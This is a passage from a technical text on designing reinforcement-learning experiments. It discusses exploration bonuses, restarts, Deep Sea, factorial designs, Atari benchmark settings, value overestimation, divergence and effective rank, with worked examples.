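An agent that spends a quarter of its time in each of four states has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of states, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, define d for an endless sequence of steps by giving later steps less weight, just as the discounted return gives later rewards less weight. An experimenter can find the shares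 in a small maze by counting visits, but has to estimate them in a video game, where screens rarely repeat.

Visitation entropy differs from policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choice of action is in a given state. An agent that walks a fixed circuit through every square has the highest possible visitation entropy, even though its policy entropy is zero. Moving at random gives high policy entropy, but visitation entropy is much lower if the agent rarely gets out of the first room. Randomising an agent's choices can even make its visits less even. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which blending two policies produces less even visits than the two policies produce on average.

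Researchers also use visitation entropy as a goal. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) trains agents in gridworlds to maximise it, with no other reward. In the maze experiments, it is only a measurement.

Jordan and colleagues measured the entropy of square-action pairs, not of squares alone. This complicates the interpretation, because the entropy of pairs is the sum of two parts:

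H(squares and actions) = H(squares) + average H(actions within a square)

With four actions, the second part can be as large as 1.39 nats. An agent could raise its score on this measure by that much just by acting more randomly in squares it has already visited.

### Rival explanations and a prediction

The full hypothesis is that a larger β makes the agent spread its visits more evenly, which leads it to the far goal and so raises the return. If a bonus did raise the return in the maze, at least two other explanations would be possible. The extra rewards could disturb the value estimates and make the agent's choices more erratic. They could also give the agent a reason to delay reaching any goal, since every extra step earns a little more, and longer episodes would cover more ground.

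One way to separate these is to record the bonuses that one agent receives and give them to a second agent at the same points in training, whatever the second agent does. The second agent's bonuses would be the same size and shrink at the same rate, but would not depend on novelty.

| Explanation | Entropy of squares as β rises | Gain in the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to actions it has rarely tried | Rises | Disappears |
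| The agent's choices become more erratic | Rises little | Mostly remains |
| The agent stays in the maze longer | Rises | Remains |

Measuring return alone would not separate any of these explanations. Measuring the entropy of the squares visited would help test whether erratic choices are responsible, but only a comparison with the second agent can separate the effect of novelty from that of longer stays.

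The experimenter should then commit to a result that would count against the claim. For example, the first link could be counted as failed if the entropy of squares over the first 20,000 episodes is less than 0.3 nats higher at β = 1.5 than at β = 0. A difference of 0.3 nats means spreading visits over about a third more squares, so anything smaller would hardly matter in a maze with two goals. The second link could be counted as failed if the entropy rises by that much but the return, excluding bonuses, does not rise. These thresholds are debatable, but they should be settled before anyone sees the results. Jordan and colleagues stated in advance the direction of each effect but not how large it had to be.

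### Experiment one: does a larger bonus spread visits?

Jordan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that raising β increases the entropy of the visited square-action pairs. They used β values of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5, with the bonus alone and with the bonus plus restarts, which experiment two examines. Training lasted 100,000 episodes. They computed the entropy from a moving average in which each new episode had a weight of 1/1,000, so the entropy mostly reflected the last few thousand episodes.

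Entropy did rise with β. The relationship was strong at first and weakened as training went on, which fits a bonus that shrinks with experience better than one that makes the agent permanently more erratic. At β = 5, the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonuses had shrunk, as the arithmetic for the 17-step route suggests. When β was too low, the agent kept going to the near goal and was unlikely to explore elsewhere.

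The β = 5 agents explored most but for a long time did little to collect the maze's rewards, so more exploration can fail to bring more reward. Bonuses also often failed to raise the score in the Atari games that Ali Taïga and colleagues tested.

The prediction was easy to meet, because a bonus that rewards rarely tried actions will almost certainly even out an agent's visits if it is large enough, and β = 5 is large for this maze. The correlation between β and entropy, which Jordan and colleagues plotted over time, also depends heavily on the runs at β = 5. With equal numbers of runs at each value, β = 5 accounts for about three quarters of the variance in β. The correlation could therefore be high even if entropy hardly differed between β = 0 and β = 1.5, so the separate curves for each β are better evidence.

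A more useful finding is that the right β seems to depend on the rewards in the environment. Jordan (2023) mentions this sensitivity when summarizing the three experiments in *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning*, the dissertation where they first appeared. But the experiment used only one pair of rewards, so this is an inference from how the agents behaved.

Changing the near goal's reward would be an easy way to test why agents with a small β get stuck. If the near goal outweighs the bonuses, lowering its reward from 5 to 2 should free the agents at a smaller β, and raising it to 8 should mean that they need a larger one. If they take too few random actions, changing the near goal's reward should matter less than changing the 2% rate. Multiplying both goal rewards and β by ten would not be a good test, because Sarsa(λ) estimates that start at zero would be ten times larger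 and the agent would make the same choices. A different result would only reveal a bug.

### Experiment two: restarts and the far room

Restart-based exploration changes where episodes begin. In the version that Jordan and colleagues tested, the probability of starting in square s is

μ(s) = (1/n(s)) / Σ (1/n(s′))

where n(s) is the number of visits to that square and the sum runs over every square the agent has visited. If the agent has visited three squares 100, 10 and 1 times, it starts in them with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. It never starts in a square it has not yet reached, so it still has to discover new squares by moving.

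The idea is a simplified form of Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed to fix two problems with earlier methods (*First return, then explore*, 2020). They call the first problem *detachment*, where an agent loses track of a promising area and stops going there. The second is *derailment*, where random exploratory actions keep the agent from getting back to the place it should explore from. For example, an agent that acts at random one step in ten has only a 0.5% chance of completing a 50-step route without a random action. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to one of them before it starts exploring.

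Jordan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that restarts make an agent spend more time far from the ordinary start. They measured the share of time that agents spent in the far room with the bonus alone and with both the bonus and restarts. They used two values of β (1.5 and 5) and four slip probabilities (1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8), since an agent that slips more often is more likely to wander into the far room by accident. Agents with restarts spent more time there in every case.

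The restart rule guarantees part of this result. If an agent has visited 99 squares 1,000 times each and a new square in the far room once, its next episode starts in the new square with 91% probability. After ten visits to that square, the probability is still 50%. The agent spends time in the far room because the experimenter's program puts it there, and this would happen even if the agent learned nothing.

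A fairer test would add occasional episodes from the ordinary start, with restarts switched off, and record how often the agent reaches the far room by itself. The prediction could fail this test, because an agent might learn to act well in the far room without learning how to get there. The experimenter could also run the restart rule with learning turned off, to see how much of the agent's time in the far room comes from placement alone.

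Another option is to count newly discovered places, since a restart can only return the agent to a place it already knows. Ecoffet and colleagues used this measure with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. As a control, they trained an agent with a count bonus that divided the environment into the same places. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, the control had found only a fraction of the places that Go-Explore found and had never earned the task's reward. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which they attribute to derailment. The measure would be less useful in a four-room maze, where an agent may soon find every square.

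Neither comparison is quite fair, because only one of the agents can restart. On the robot task, Go-Explore returned to places by restoring a saved state of the simulator. A real robot cannot be reset to an earlier state in this way, and neither can a program that deals with people. Strehl and Littman point out that even being able to return to one fixed start makes learning easier in theory, and that the most natural form of the problem does not include this ability. Being able to restart anywhere is a greater advantage. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that learns to travel back to a chosen place. Testing that version against an agent with an exploration bonus would show whether returning before exploring helps when neither agent can restore a saved state.

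Jordan and colleagues set the step size to a quarter of the slip probability to avoid retuning it each time, so it fell from 1/12 to 1/32 as slips became rarer. This does not affect comparisons between the two methods at the same slip probability. But if an agent spends less time in the far room when slips are rare, the cause could be the rarer slips themselves or slower learning from the smaller step size. Repeating the experiment with one step size throughout would separate these two effects.

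### Experiment three: does the policy improve everywhere?

An agent that always begins in the same square gets little practice in squares off its usual route. Jordan and colleagues asked whether exploration methods quickly improve the policy in all squares or only in those that the agent visits often. They measured the distance between the value function of the learned policy, v^π, and the best possible one, v*:

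‖v^π − v*‖ = √( Σₛ (v^π(s) − v*(s))² )

Because the agents take random actions 2% of the time, v* is the best that any policy with that handicap can achieve. A distance of zero means that the agent acts as well as possible from every square. The distance measures how good the policy is, not how accurate the agent's own estimates are. The experiment ran for up to 200,000 episodes and also included plain Sarsa(λ) and a version that started each episode in a square chosen uniformly at random.

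The exploration methods improved the policy over more of the maze than plain Sarsa(λ) did, and those with restarts improved it over the largest area. This is the most informative of the three experiments, mainly because it included a version with random starts, whose result was not certain in advance. That version performed about as well as the methods that favoured rarely visited squares. In this maze, the benefit seems to come from starting in many different places, and keeping track of visits seems to add little. This might not hold in a large environment, where most random starting points could be useless.

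The distance is a single number, so different failures can produce the same result. It is 10 whether the policy loses 1 unit of value in each of 100 squares or 5 units in each of four squares. The first pattern suggests a small problem everywhere, and the second suggests that the agent has missed part of the maze. A square-by-square map of the losses would be a more direct answer to the original question.

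None of the methods came close to the optimal value function, which surprised Jordan and colleagues. They suggested that the constant step size might be partly responsible, but left this for future work. With a step size of 1/12, an estimate depends mostly on the last two dozen or so outcomes, so a run of unlucky slips can make a good action look worse than a bad one. If this is the cause, gradually reducing the step size should bring the policy closer to optimal under every method.

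A rival explanation is that the agents rarely tried the alternatives. In a maze of 100 squares, 200,000 random starts would put the agent in each square about 2,000 times. But if it chose randomly among four actions 2% of the time, it would try any given inferior-looking action only about ten times in those 2,000 starts. It would pass through most squares at other times too, but some of its estimates could still be badly out of date. If this is the cause, more random actions during training should help even if the step size stays the same. The experimenter would need to evaluate every policy with the same 2% of random actions, because otherwise v* would change too.

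These experiments take little computation in a small maze, but 100 runs may be impossible in a larger environment. For such cases, Jordan and colleagues propose saving a copy of a partly trained agent, training the agent briefly with one exploration method, measuring the change, then restoring the saved copy to try the next method. Every method then starts from the same agent, which removes one source of chance differences. The result applies only to that agent at that stage of training, and the experimenter would need another measure of progress wherever v* is unknown.

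## Choosing environments and varying one property at a time

The four-room maze was a good place to study exploration because its near goal could trap an agent that explored too little. In a maze with only one goal, agents with large and small bonuses might have earned the same return, and the experiment would have shown little. An experimenter should look for an environment where the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results.

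Suppose we want to know whether an exploration bonus should count visits over the agent's whole lifetime or only within the current episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) describes a simple environment that separates the two. The agent starts at the entrance to M corridors. Each takes a whole episode to walk, and only one has a reward at the end. A per-episode bonus is the same in every corridor, so the agent has no reason to switch, and the chance that it settles on the right one is 1/M. A lifetime bonus shrinks in a corridor the agent has often visited, so the others become more attractive. Both bonuses would succeed when M is 1, but the per-episode bonus should fail 95% of the time when M is 20.

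Henaff and colleagues tested this on a map of corridors and dead ends from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks. The map stayed the same in every episode. Agents trained with the lifetime bonus earned an average reward of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Agents trained with the per-episode bonus averaged 0.10, and their rewards varied widely across five runs.

Once the experimenter has an environment in which the hypotheses predict different results, they can vary the property on which the hypotheses differ and hold the rest fixed. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) presents a collection of experiments designed this way. One experiment, *memory length*, varies partial observability. The agent sees a clue, −1 or +1, at the first step, and must choose the matching action at step N. Raising N means the agent must remember the clue for longer, but the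 amount it must remember stays the same.

DQN has no memory and failed at every length above 1. A2C, an actor-critic method used here with a memory network, did well up to about 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that. Osband and colleagues attribute the sharp cutoff to A2C's training procedure, which traced errors back through only 30 steps. If they are right, tracing errors back through 60 steps should move the cutoff to about 60, but they did not test this.

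The suite varies noise by repeating five basic tasks with random errors added to the reward, at five sizes from 0.1 to 10. It runs each task only four times at each size, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to compare neighbouring sizes.

### Deep Sea

The best-known experiment in the Behaviour Suite is *Deep Sea*, a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top-left corner and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The agent receives an extra reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step, for a return of 0.99.

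An agent that moves at random goes right on all N moves with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Osband and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes on grids from N = 10 to N = 50.

| N | Average wait for a random success | Chance of any success in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 episodes | Over 99.9% |
| 14 | 16,384 episodes | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 episodes | 1% |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ episodes | About 1 in 100 billion |

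An agent that learns from the small penalties does even worse than a random one, because it learns to go left. The suite's DQN takes a random action 5% of the time, so if it prefers left everywhere, it moves right with probability 0.025 at each step. Its chance of reaching the reward on the smallest grid is then about 1 in 10¹⁶ per episode.

In each square, a random but fixed rule determines which of the two actions moves the agent left and which moves it right. Otherwise, an agent that tends to repeat the same action could reach the reward in its first few episodes, and the experimenter might mistake this habit for good exploration.

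Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only Bootstrapped DQN solved large grids. It trains several value networks and uses their disagreement to judge what it has yet to learn. The growth in its learning time is better evidence than its score on any one grid, since even an agent that moves at random finds the reward at N = 10. Going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the time that agent needs by 1,024, but would multiply learning time by only 8 if it grew with the cube of N. A method whose learning time grows slowly must be exploring deliberately, though the curve doesn't show how.

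To find out how, one can vary the supposed mechanism. Osband and colleagues trained Bootstrapped DQN with 1, 3, 10 and 30 networks. Agents with 1 or 3 networks could not solve large grids. Agents with 30 solved them reliably but were not much better than agents with 10. More networks helped on most of the suite's tasks, but the gains were largest on the exploration tasks, as one would expect if disagreement between networks guides exploration.

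### What else changes with N

Raising N makes the reward harder to find, but it also lengthens the episode and adds squares to learn about, either of which could slow a method down on large grids. The Behaviour Suite does not separate these effects, but a few extra environments would.

One way to lengthen the episode without making the reward harder to find is to put a corridor, where both actions lead forward, in front of a small Deep Sea. The experimenter can add states by showing the agent one of three coloured labels, drawn at random for each episode, that has no effect on transitions or rewards. An agent that stores its estimates in a table must then learn about every square separately for each label.

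| Environment | Steps per episode | States the agent can reach | Chance of random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, N = 10 | 10 | 55 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10-step corridor, then Deep Sea, N = 10 | 20 | 65 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The same, with three labels | 20 | 195 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Deep Sea, N = 20 | 20 | 210 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The environment in each row differs from the one above it mainly in one property. If learning time rises sharply when the corridor appears, long episodes are the problem. If it rises sharply only in the last row, the problem is finding the reward. The third row is a weaker test for an agent that uses a neural network, because the network might learn to ignore the labels.

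### Similarity between episodes

Many tasks change from one episode to the next, as when a robot has to work in a different house each day. In an experiment by Henaff and colleagues, an agent had to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal without touching the lava walls. The program drew a map at random from a fixed set for each episode, and the experimenters varied how much the episodes had in common by changing the number of maps in the set.

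One experiment compared two bonuses based on the agent's position on the map. The lifetime bonus was 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that position in all of training. The per-episode bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 for later visits. Without a bonus, agents earned almost no reward.

| Number of maps | Similarity between episodes | Reward, lifetime bonus | Reward, per-episode bonus |
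|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

They attribute this to the lifetime bonus running out at positions the agent visited on earlier maps. When a later map puts the goal at one of those positions, the agent has no incentive to go there.

With more maps, the agent also gets less practice on each one, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because agents with the per-episode bonus lost just as much practice and still did well.

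The similarity column is weaker evidence than it seems because it only reflects the number of maps. It measures how closely position values match between two maps drawn at random. Two different maps score about 0.2 regardless of how many maps are in the set. The average is higher for small sets only because the same map is sometimes drawn twice. With three maps, that happens a third of the time, so the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

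A better test keeps the maps endlessly varied and changes what the bonus counts. MiniHack displays short messages, such as "The door opens!", which mean much the same on every map. When the bonus counted messages instead of positions, the similarity rose to 0.95 and the agent with the lifetime bonus earned 0.99. Varied maps alone therefore don't make a lifetime bonus fail, and it failed when the things it counted had different values on different maps.

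### Factorial designs and interactions

Henaff and colleagues varied the messages and the bonus independently, testing all four combinations on the endless maps. An experiment that tests every combination of the chosen settings has a *factorial design*, which Hooker recommended.

| What the bonus counts | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus | Lifetime minus per-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
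| Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | +0.40 |

Two factors have an *interaction* when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Its size here is the difference between the bonus type's effects in the two rows, 0.40 − (−0.87) = 1.27. This would be close to zero if the factors worked independently. The average effect of the bonus type is misleading because the per-episode bonus looks better by about 0.24 over both rows, but it is better by 0.87 in one row and worse by 0.40 in the other.

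Changing one factor at a time would also have misled the experimenter about how two changes combine. A lifetime bonus on positions scored 0.00. Switching from positions to messages raised the score to 0.99, and switching from a lifetime to a per-episode bonus raised it to 0.87, but making both changes raised it only to 0.59. Someone who had tried each change only separately might expect the combination to work at least as well.

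That last figure comes from five runs with a spread of 0.49, about what three successes and two failures would produce. The size of the interaction is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Even if the per-episode bonus had scored a perfect 1 with messages, the switch would have raised its score by only 0.13, compared with 0.99 for the lifetime bonus.

An interaction generally takes more runs to measure than a difference between two cells. With the same number of runs in every cell, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so equal precision takes twice as many runs per cell. An interaction can also arise from the scale of the scores. If one agent already scores 0.99, a change that helps a weaker agent can barely raise that score. A reversal of the ranking, as in the table, is more convincing because no rescaling of the scores can remove it.

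Components of a learning method can also interact. DQN's developers trained it with the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss, which gives large errors less influence than squared error does. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found that with the Adam optimiser, squared error worked much better than the Huber loss on all nine of their small environments. With RMSProp on Atari games, the Huber loss tended to be better. The Huber loss was therefore a reasonable choice for DQN's original optimiser, but researchers who later changed only the optimiser kept a loss that didn't suit the new one.

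An interaction sometimes suggests that two factors matter only through their combination. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to move an object to a target, varying the *time unit* (how long each action lasts) and the *action range* (how strong an action can be). The best action range was inversely proportional to the time unit. The product of the two limits how far the object can move in one step, so that distance may be what matters. One could test this by changing both settings while keeping their product the same, which should make little difference if the explanation is right.

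The drawback of a factorial design is its size. Six properties with two settings each make 64 environments, and testing three algorithms ten times in each environment takes 1,920 runs. Changing one property at a time from a default takes seven environments and 210 runs. A sensible compromise is to cross only the two or three properties that should interact if the hypothesis is true.

### Environments with adjustable properties

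Experimenters can build such environments themselves or use software that generates them. MDP Playground provides small tasks with a separate setting for each property, so an experimenter can change one and leave the rest at their default values. To vary the sparsity of rewards, for example, the user sets the share of possible state sequences that earn a reward. DQN took about 35 seconds to train for 20,000 steps on one laptop core, so an experiment with five reward delays and ten runs of each took about half an hour.

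Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate tasks with continuous actions in which the experimenter knows the best action in every state. A fixed random network, hidden from the agent, turns each state into a target action. If d is the average distance between the agent's action and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, the basic reward for a step is

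r = max(0, 1 − 4d)

An agent that is off by 0.1 therefore earns 0.6. Because the maximum is always 1, the experimenter can calculate exactly how much reward the agent loses at every step. In most benchmarks, nobody knows the best possible score.

| | Behaviour Suite | MDP Playground | Synthetic Monitoring Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable properties | Problem size, memory length, reward noise, reward scale | Reward delay and density, noise, irrelevant features, image observations, time unit, action range | Number of state and action dimensions, interval between rewards, minimum rewarded accuracy, accuracy needed to survive, complexity of the best policy |
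| Actions | Discrete | Discrete or continuous | Continuous |
| What the experimenter knows | The best possible return | The true state behind each observation | The best action in every state |
| Main limitation | Different properties vary in different environments | Very simple dynamics | The best action always has the highest immediate reward |

The synthetic environments cannot test whether an agent will give up reward now to earn more later, as it must in Deep Sea, because their tasks never require it. The zero point of the reward also needs care, because an agent that always chooses the middle of the action range earns more than zero. Pleiss and colleagues state that this agent earns nothing, since its average distance from the target is 0.25, but about half the time it is closer than that and earns something. With four action dimensions and evenly spread targets, it earns roughly 0.12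 per step.

Pleiss and colleagues varied the six properties one at a time for three standard algorithms, with ten runs each. PPO handled long intervals between rewards best. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance declined fastest as the number of dimensions grew, and SAC was the most robust to that growth. Pleiss and colleagues present these results as a check that the environments work, not as discoveries. All three algorithms used a software library's default hyperparameters, so tuning might change the pattern. Because only one property varied at a time, the design could not detect interactions between properties.

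They attribute PPO's advantage to how it spreads credit for a reward over earlier actions. One could test this by switching off that component and checking whether the advantage disappears only when the intervals are long.

### Atari settings that differ without notice

Researchers who use a standard benchmark may unintentionally vary its properties. Most run Atari games through software libraries whose settings change the task. Castro trained DQN under different settings, with five runs of each, and found that several settings greatly affected performance.

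*Frame skip* is the number of frames for which the game repeats each action. Experiments with the software originally used 5, but the DQN experiments used 4, which is now the usual value. Like the time unit in MDP Playground, frame skip determines how often the agent can act, but it also affects discounting. With a frame skip of 4 and γ at 0.99, a reward 400 frames away is 100 decisions away and keeps 37% of its value. With a frame skip of 1, it is 400 decisions away and keeps 2%. An experimenter who lowers the frame skip from 4 to 1 would therefore also have to raise γ to about 0.9975 to change only how often the agent acts.

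The set of actions can differ too. In the game Phoenix, many joystick positions do the same thing, and most libraries reduce the 18 actions to 8 by default. Castro found that using the reduced sets instead of all 18 could change the results considerably.

Another setting determines whether an episode ends when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent learns that no reward follows the loss, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive. By default, the libraries CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode when a life is lost, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue it. Two laboratories could therefore test the same algorithm on the same game and get different results because they used different libraries. An experimenter should record these settings and use the same ones for every method. If the hypothesis concerns one of the settings,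 the experimenter should vary it as a factor in the design.

### Are small environments only toys?

Many researchers doubt that results from small environments apply to large ones. Obando-Ceron and Castro report that major conferences rarely accept a new method without experiments on a large benchmark. To test whether small environments can give similar results, they repeated the study that introduced Rainbow, but used four classic control problems and five miniature Atari games. As in the original study, they added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time and removed them from Rainbow one at a time.

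As on Atari, the full combination was the best overall choice, and the value of each component varied between environments. But learning the distribution of returns, which had helped in the original study, could lower scores when added to DQN on Acrobot, a swinging-pendulum task, and on the miniature version of Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised scores on other tasks. A researcher who had worked only on these tasks might have left out a component that was valuable on Atari.

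The finding about the loss function has stronger support because it came from small environments and then held on 60 Atari games. On those games, Adam with squared error performed much better than RMSProp with the Huber loss. The comparison changed both the optimizer and the loss, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Other findings from toy tasks have also carried over to larger environments. Rajan and colleagues found that the time unit had a best value in their toy task. When they then tuned it on larger simulated robots, performance doubled in some cases. They also traced Rainbow's unexpectedly poor performance on a toy task to a faulty implementation of its exploration noise, and the same fault appeared in larger environments. However, they warn that the best hyperparameter values do not carry over, and that toy tasks may miss finer differences between agents.

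Henaff and colleagues also compared the bonuses in Habitat, a realistic simulator of building interiors, and in Montezuma's Revenge, replacing the counts with bonuses that work on images. The per-episode bonus did well in Habitat, where the building changes between episodes, and badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game stays the same. The lifetime bonus showed the opposite pattern. This matches the prediction from the small maps, but they did only three runs of each, and the two environments differ in many ways besides how similar their episodes are.

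These examples come from researchers who were arguing for small environments or for a particular method, so they are weak evidence of how often such findings fail to carry over. They do suggest that a claim about a property, such as the effect of changing maps, is more likely to hold elsewhere than a ranking of components or a hyperparameter value. A single small environment can also refute a general claim. For example, failure on Deep Sea refutes the claim that a method explores well everywhere, even if the method plays many Atari games well.

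The most direct way to find out whether a property matters in a large environment is to vary it there. MDP Playground includes software that adds delays, noise and other difficulties to Atari games and simulated robots. When Rajan and colleagues used it to delay rewards in the Atari game Qbert, DQN's performance fell, as it had on the toy tasks. The results in the large environments were noisier, partly because those environments already contain some of the same difficulties.

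## Measuring what happens inside a learning agent

When Rajan and colleagues delayed the rewards in Qbert, DQN's score fell, but the reason was not clear from the score alone. The delay might have made the agent's value estimates wrong, or it might have kept the agent from reaching rewarding states at all. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to measure an internal quantity. However, most internal quantities can change for several reasons, and some can improve while the agent gets worse.

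### Overestimated values

DQN estimates the value of each action, meaning the return it can expect if it takes that action and then keeps choosing the best one. After each step it moves its estimate toward a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the agent's highest estimate Q for any action a′ available in s′. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

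Taking the maximum creates an upward bias. Suppose 18 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, uniform random error between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the 18 estimates is too high by about 0.89 on average. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that this average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states.

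Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the next action and an older copy of the network to estimate its value. To measure overestimation, they averaged the agent's highest estimate over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. They then ran the trained agent and averaged the discounted return it collected from each state it visited. DQN's estimates exceeded its returns in all 49 games tested. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its returns in the games they show. Its median human-normalised score was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN.

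The two agents differed only in the target and used hyperparameters tuned for DQN, so the new target very probably caused the higher scores. It is less certain that the target raised scores by reducing overestimation. In two games, DQN's score fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply, which fits that explanation. But Double DQN scored only half as much as DQN in Centipede.

Overestimation can be harmless. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. If the agent estimates them at 15 and 14, it is off by 5 but still picks the better action. If it estimates them at 10 and 11, it is off by only 1 on average but picks the worse one. The choice depends on the difference between the estimates. The standard measurement mostly misses this difference because the agent collects returns only for the actions it takes.

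The achieved return can also be wrong. Suppose an agent would earn a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If a time limit ends the episode after 50 more steps, the recorded return is only 39.5, and a perfect estimate appears to be 60.5 too high. Random actions during evaluation have a similar effect, because they lower the return and the estimates are for the policy without them.

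*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) later showed more clearly that reducing overestimation does not reliably make an agent better. The researchers trained two value estimators that each supply the other's targets. When the estimators shared most of the network, the agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games and scored higher in 47. Its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) was 31% higher. Giving each estimator its own network reduced overestimation much further, often to the point of underestimation, but the gain in score over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own store of experiences as well reduced overestimation again, and performance dropped substantially. Separate networks and stores also change how the agent learns, so the differences in score can't be attributed to overestimation alone.

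### Diverging values

Value estimates can also grow without limit when an agent combines bootstrapping, function approximation (using one set of weights for many states) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another produced). This combination is known in reinforcement learning theory as the *deadly triad*.

A two-state example shows how. The agent estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. The first state leads to the second, and the agent updates only the first. Each update changes w in proportion to

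γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

With γ at 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and is more than 11,000 times its original size after 100 updates. Updating the second state often enough would pull w back down.

DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, stated six hypotheses and tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as *soft-diverging* if any estimate exceeded 100.

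| Hypothesis | Soft-diverging runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded divergence is uncommon | Many, but none grew without bound | Supported |
| Correcting for overestimation helps | 61% without the correction, 33% with it | Supported |
| Taking the target's value from an older copy of the network also helps | 33% without the copy, about 10% with it | Supported |
| Using more real rewards before bootstrapping helps | 94% with one reward, 21% with ten | Supported |
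| Larger networks diverge less | 53% for small networks, 67% for larger ones | Contradicted |
| Replaying surprising experiences more often makes divergence more likely | 52% without this, 77% at the strongest setting | Supported |

The last three rows are for plain Q-learning. The study is a good example of a hypothesis-driven experiment, and its results contradicted the hypothesis about network size.

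The threshold of 100 is easy to compute but crude. An estimate of 90 passes even in a game where the best possible return is 2. A single estimate above the threshold is enough to flag a run, though many runs recovered after their estimates had passed a million. Runs with impossible values tended to score worse. But large networks produced the best scores as well as the most soft divergence under Q-learning, and the best single configuration used the plain Q-learning target, the least stable of the four tested.

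### Effective rank

A value network can fail even if its estimates stay within bounds. The layer before the output turns each state into a list of numbers called *features*, and the output layer computes values as weighted sums of these features. If the features of different states become too alike, the network can no longer give those states different values.

*Effective rank* is meant to detect this. The researcher puts the features of a batch of states into a table, with one row per state, and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

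(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (sum of all σ) ≥ 0.99

If the singular values are 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the first three make up 99.1% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that effective rank fell sharply as agents trained on fixed datasets. On Atari, networks with 512 features ended with an effective rank between 20 and 100, and performance generally fell with the rank.

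They also tested, in a small gridworld where they could compute the optimal values exactly, how well a weighted sum of the learned features could reproduce those values. The error grew as the rank collapsed. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network directly on the optimal values or, on Atari, when they trained it to predict observed returns without bootstrapping. They then added a penalty, σ²max − σ²min, to keep the largest singular value from growing much larger than the smallest. With small offline datasets, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 games they tried, by a median of 74.5%, and improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline learning, on 11 of the 16. For agents that collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

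The earlier results suggested that low rank might cause poor performance, although Kumar and colleagues described the penalty as treating only a symptom. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a wider range of agents in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. Rank and performance were again correlated when they varied little besides the learning rate of one algorithm, but the correlation disappeared and almost reversed when they included more kinds of model and a wider range of hyperparameters. Some agents scored excellently despite collapsed ranks, and some with high ranks scored poorly.

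One reason was the *activation function*, which each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input, while tanh varies smoothly between −1 and 1. Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents with 256 hyperparameter configurations on two games and compared the agents above the median rank with those below it.

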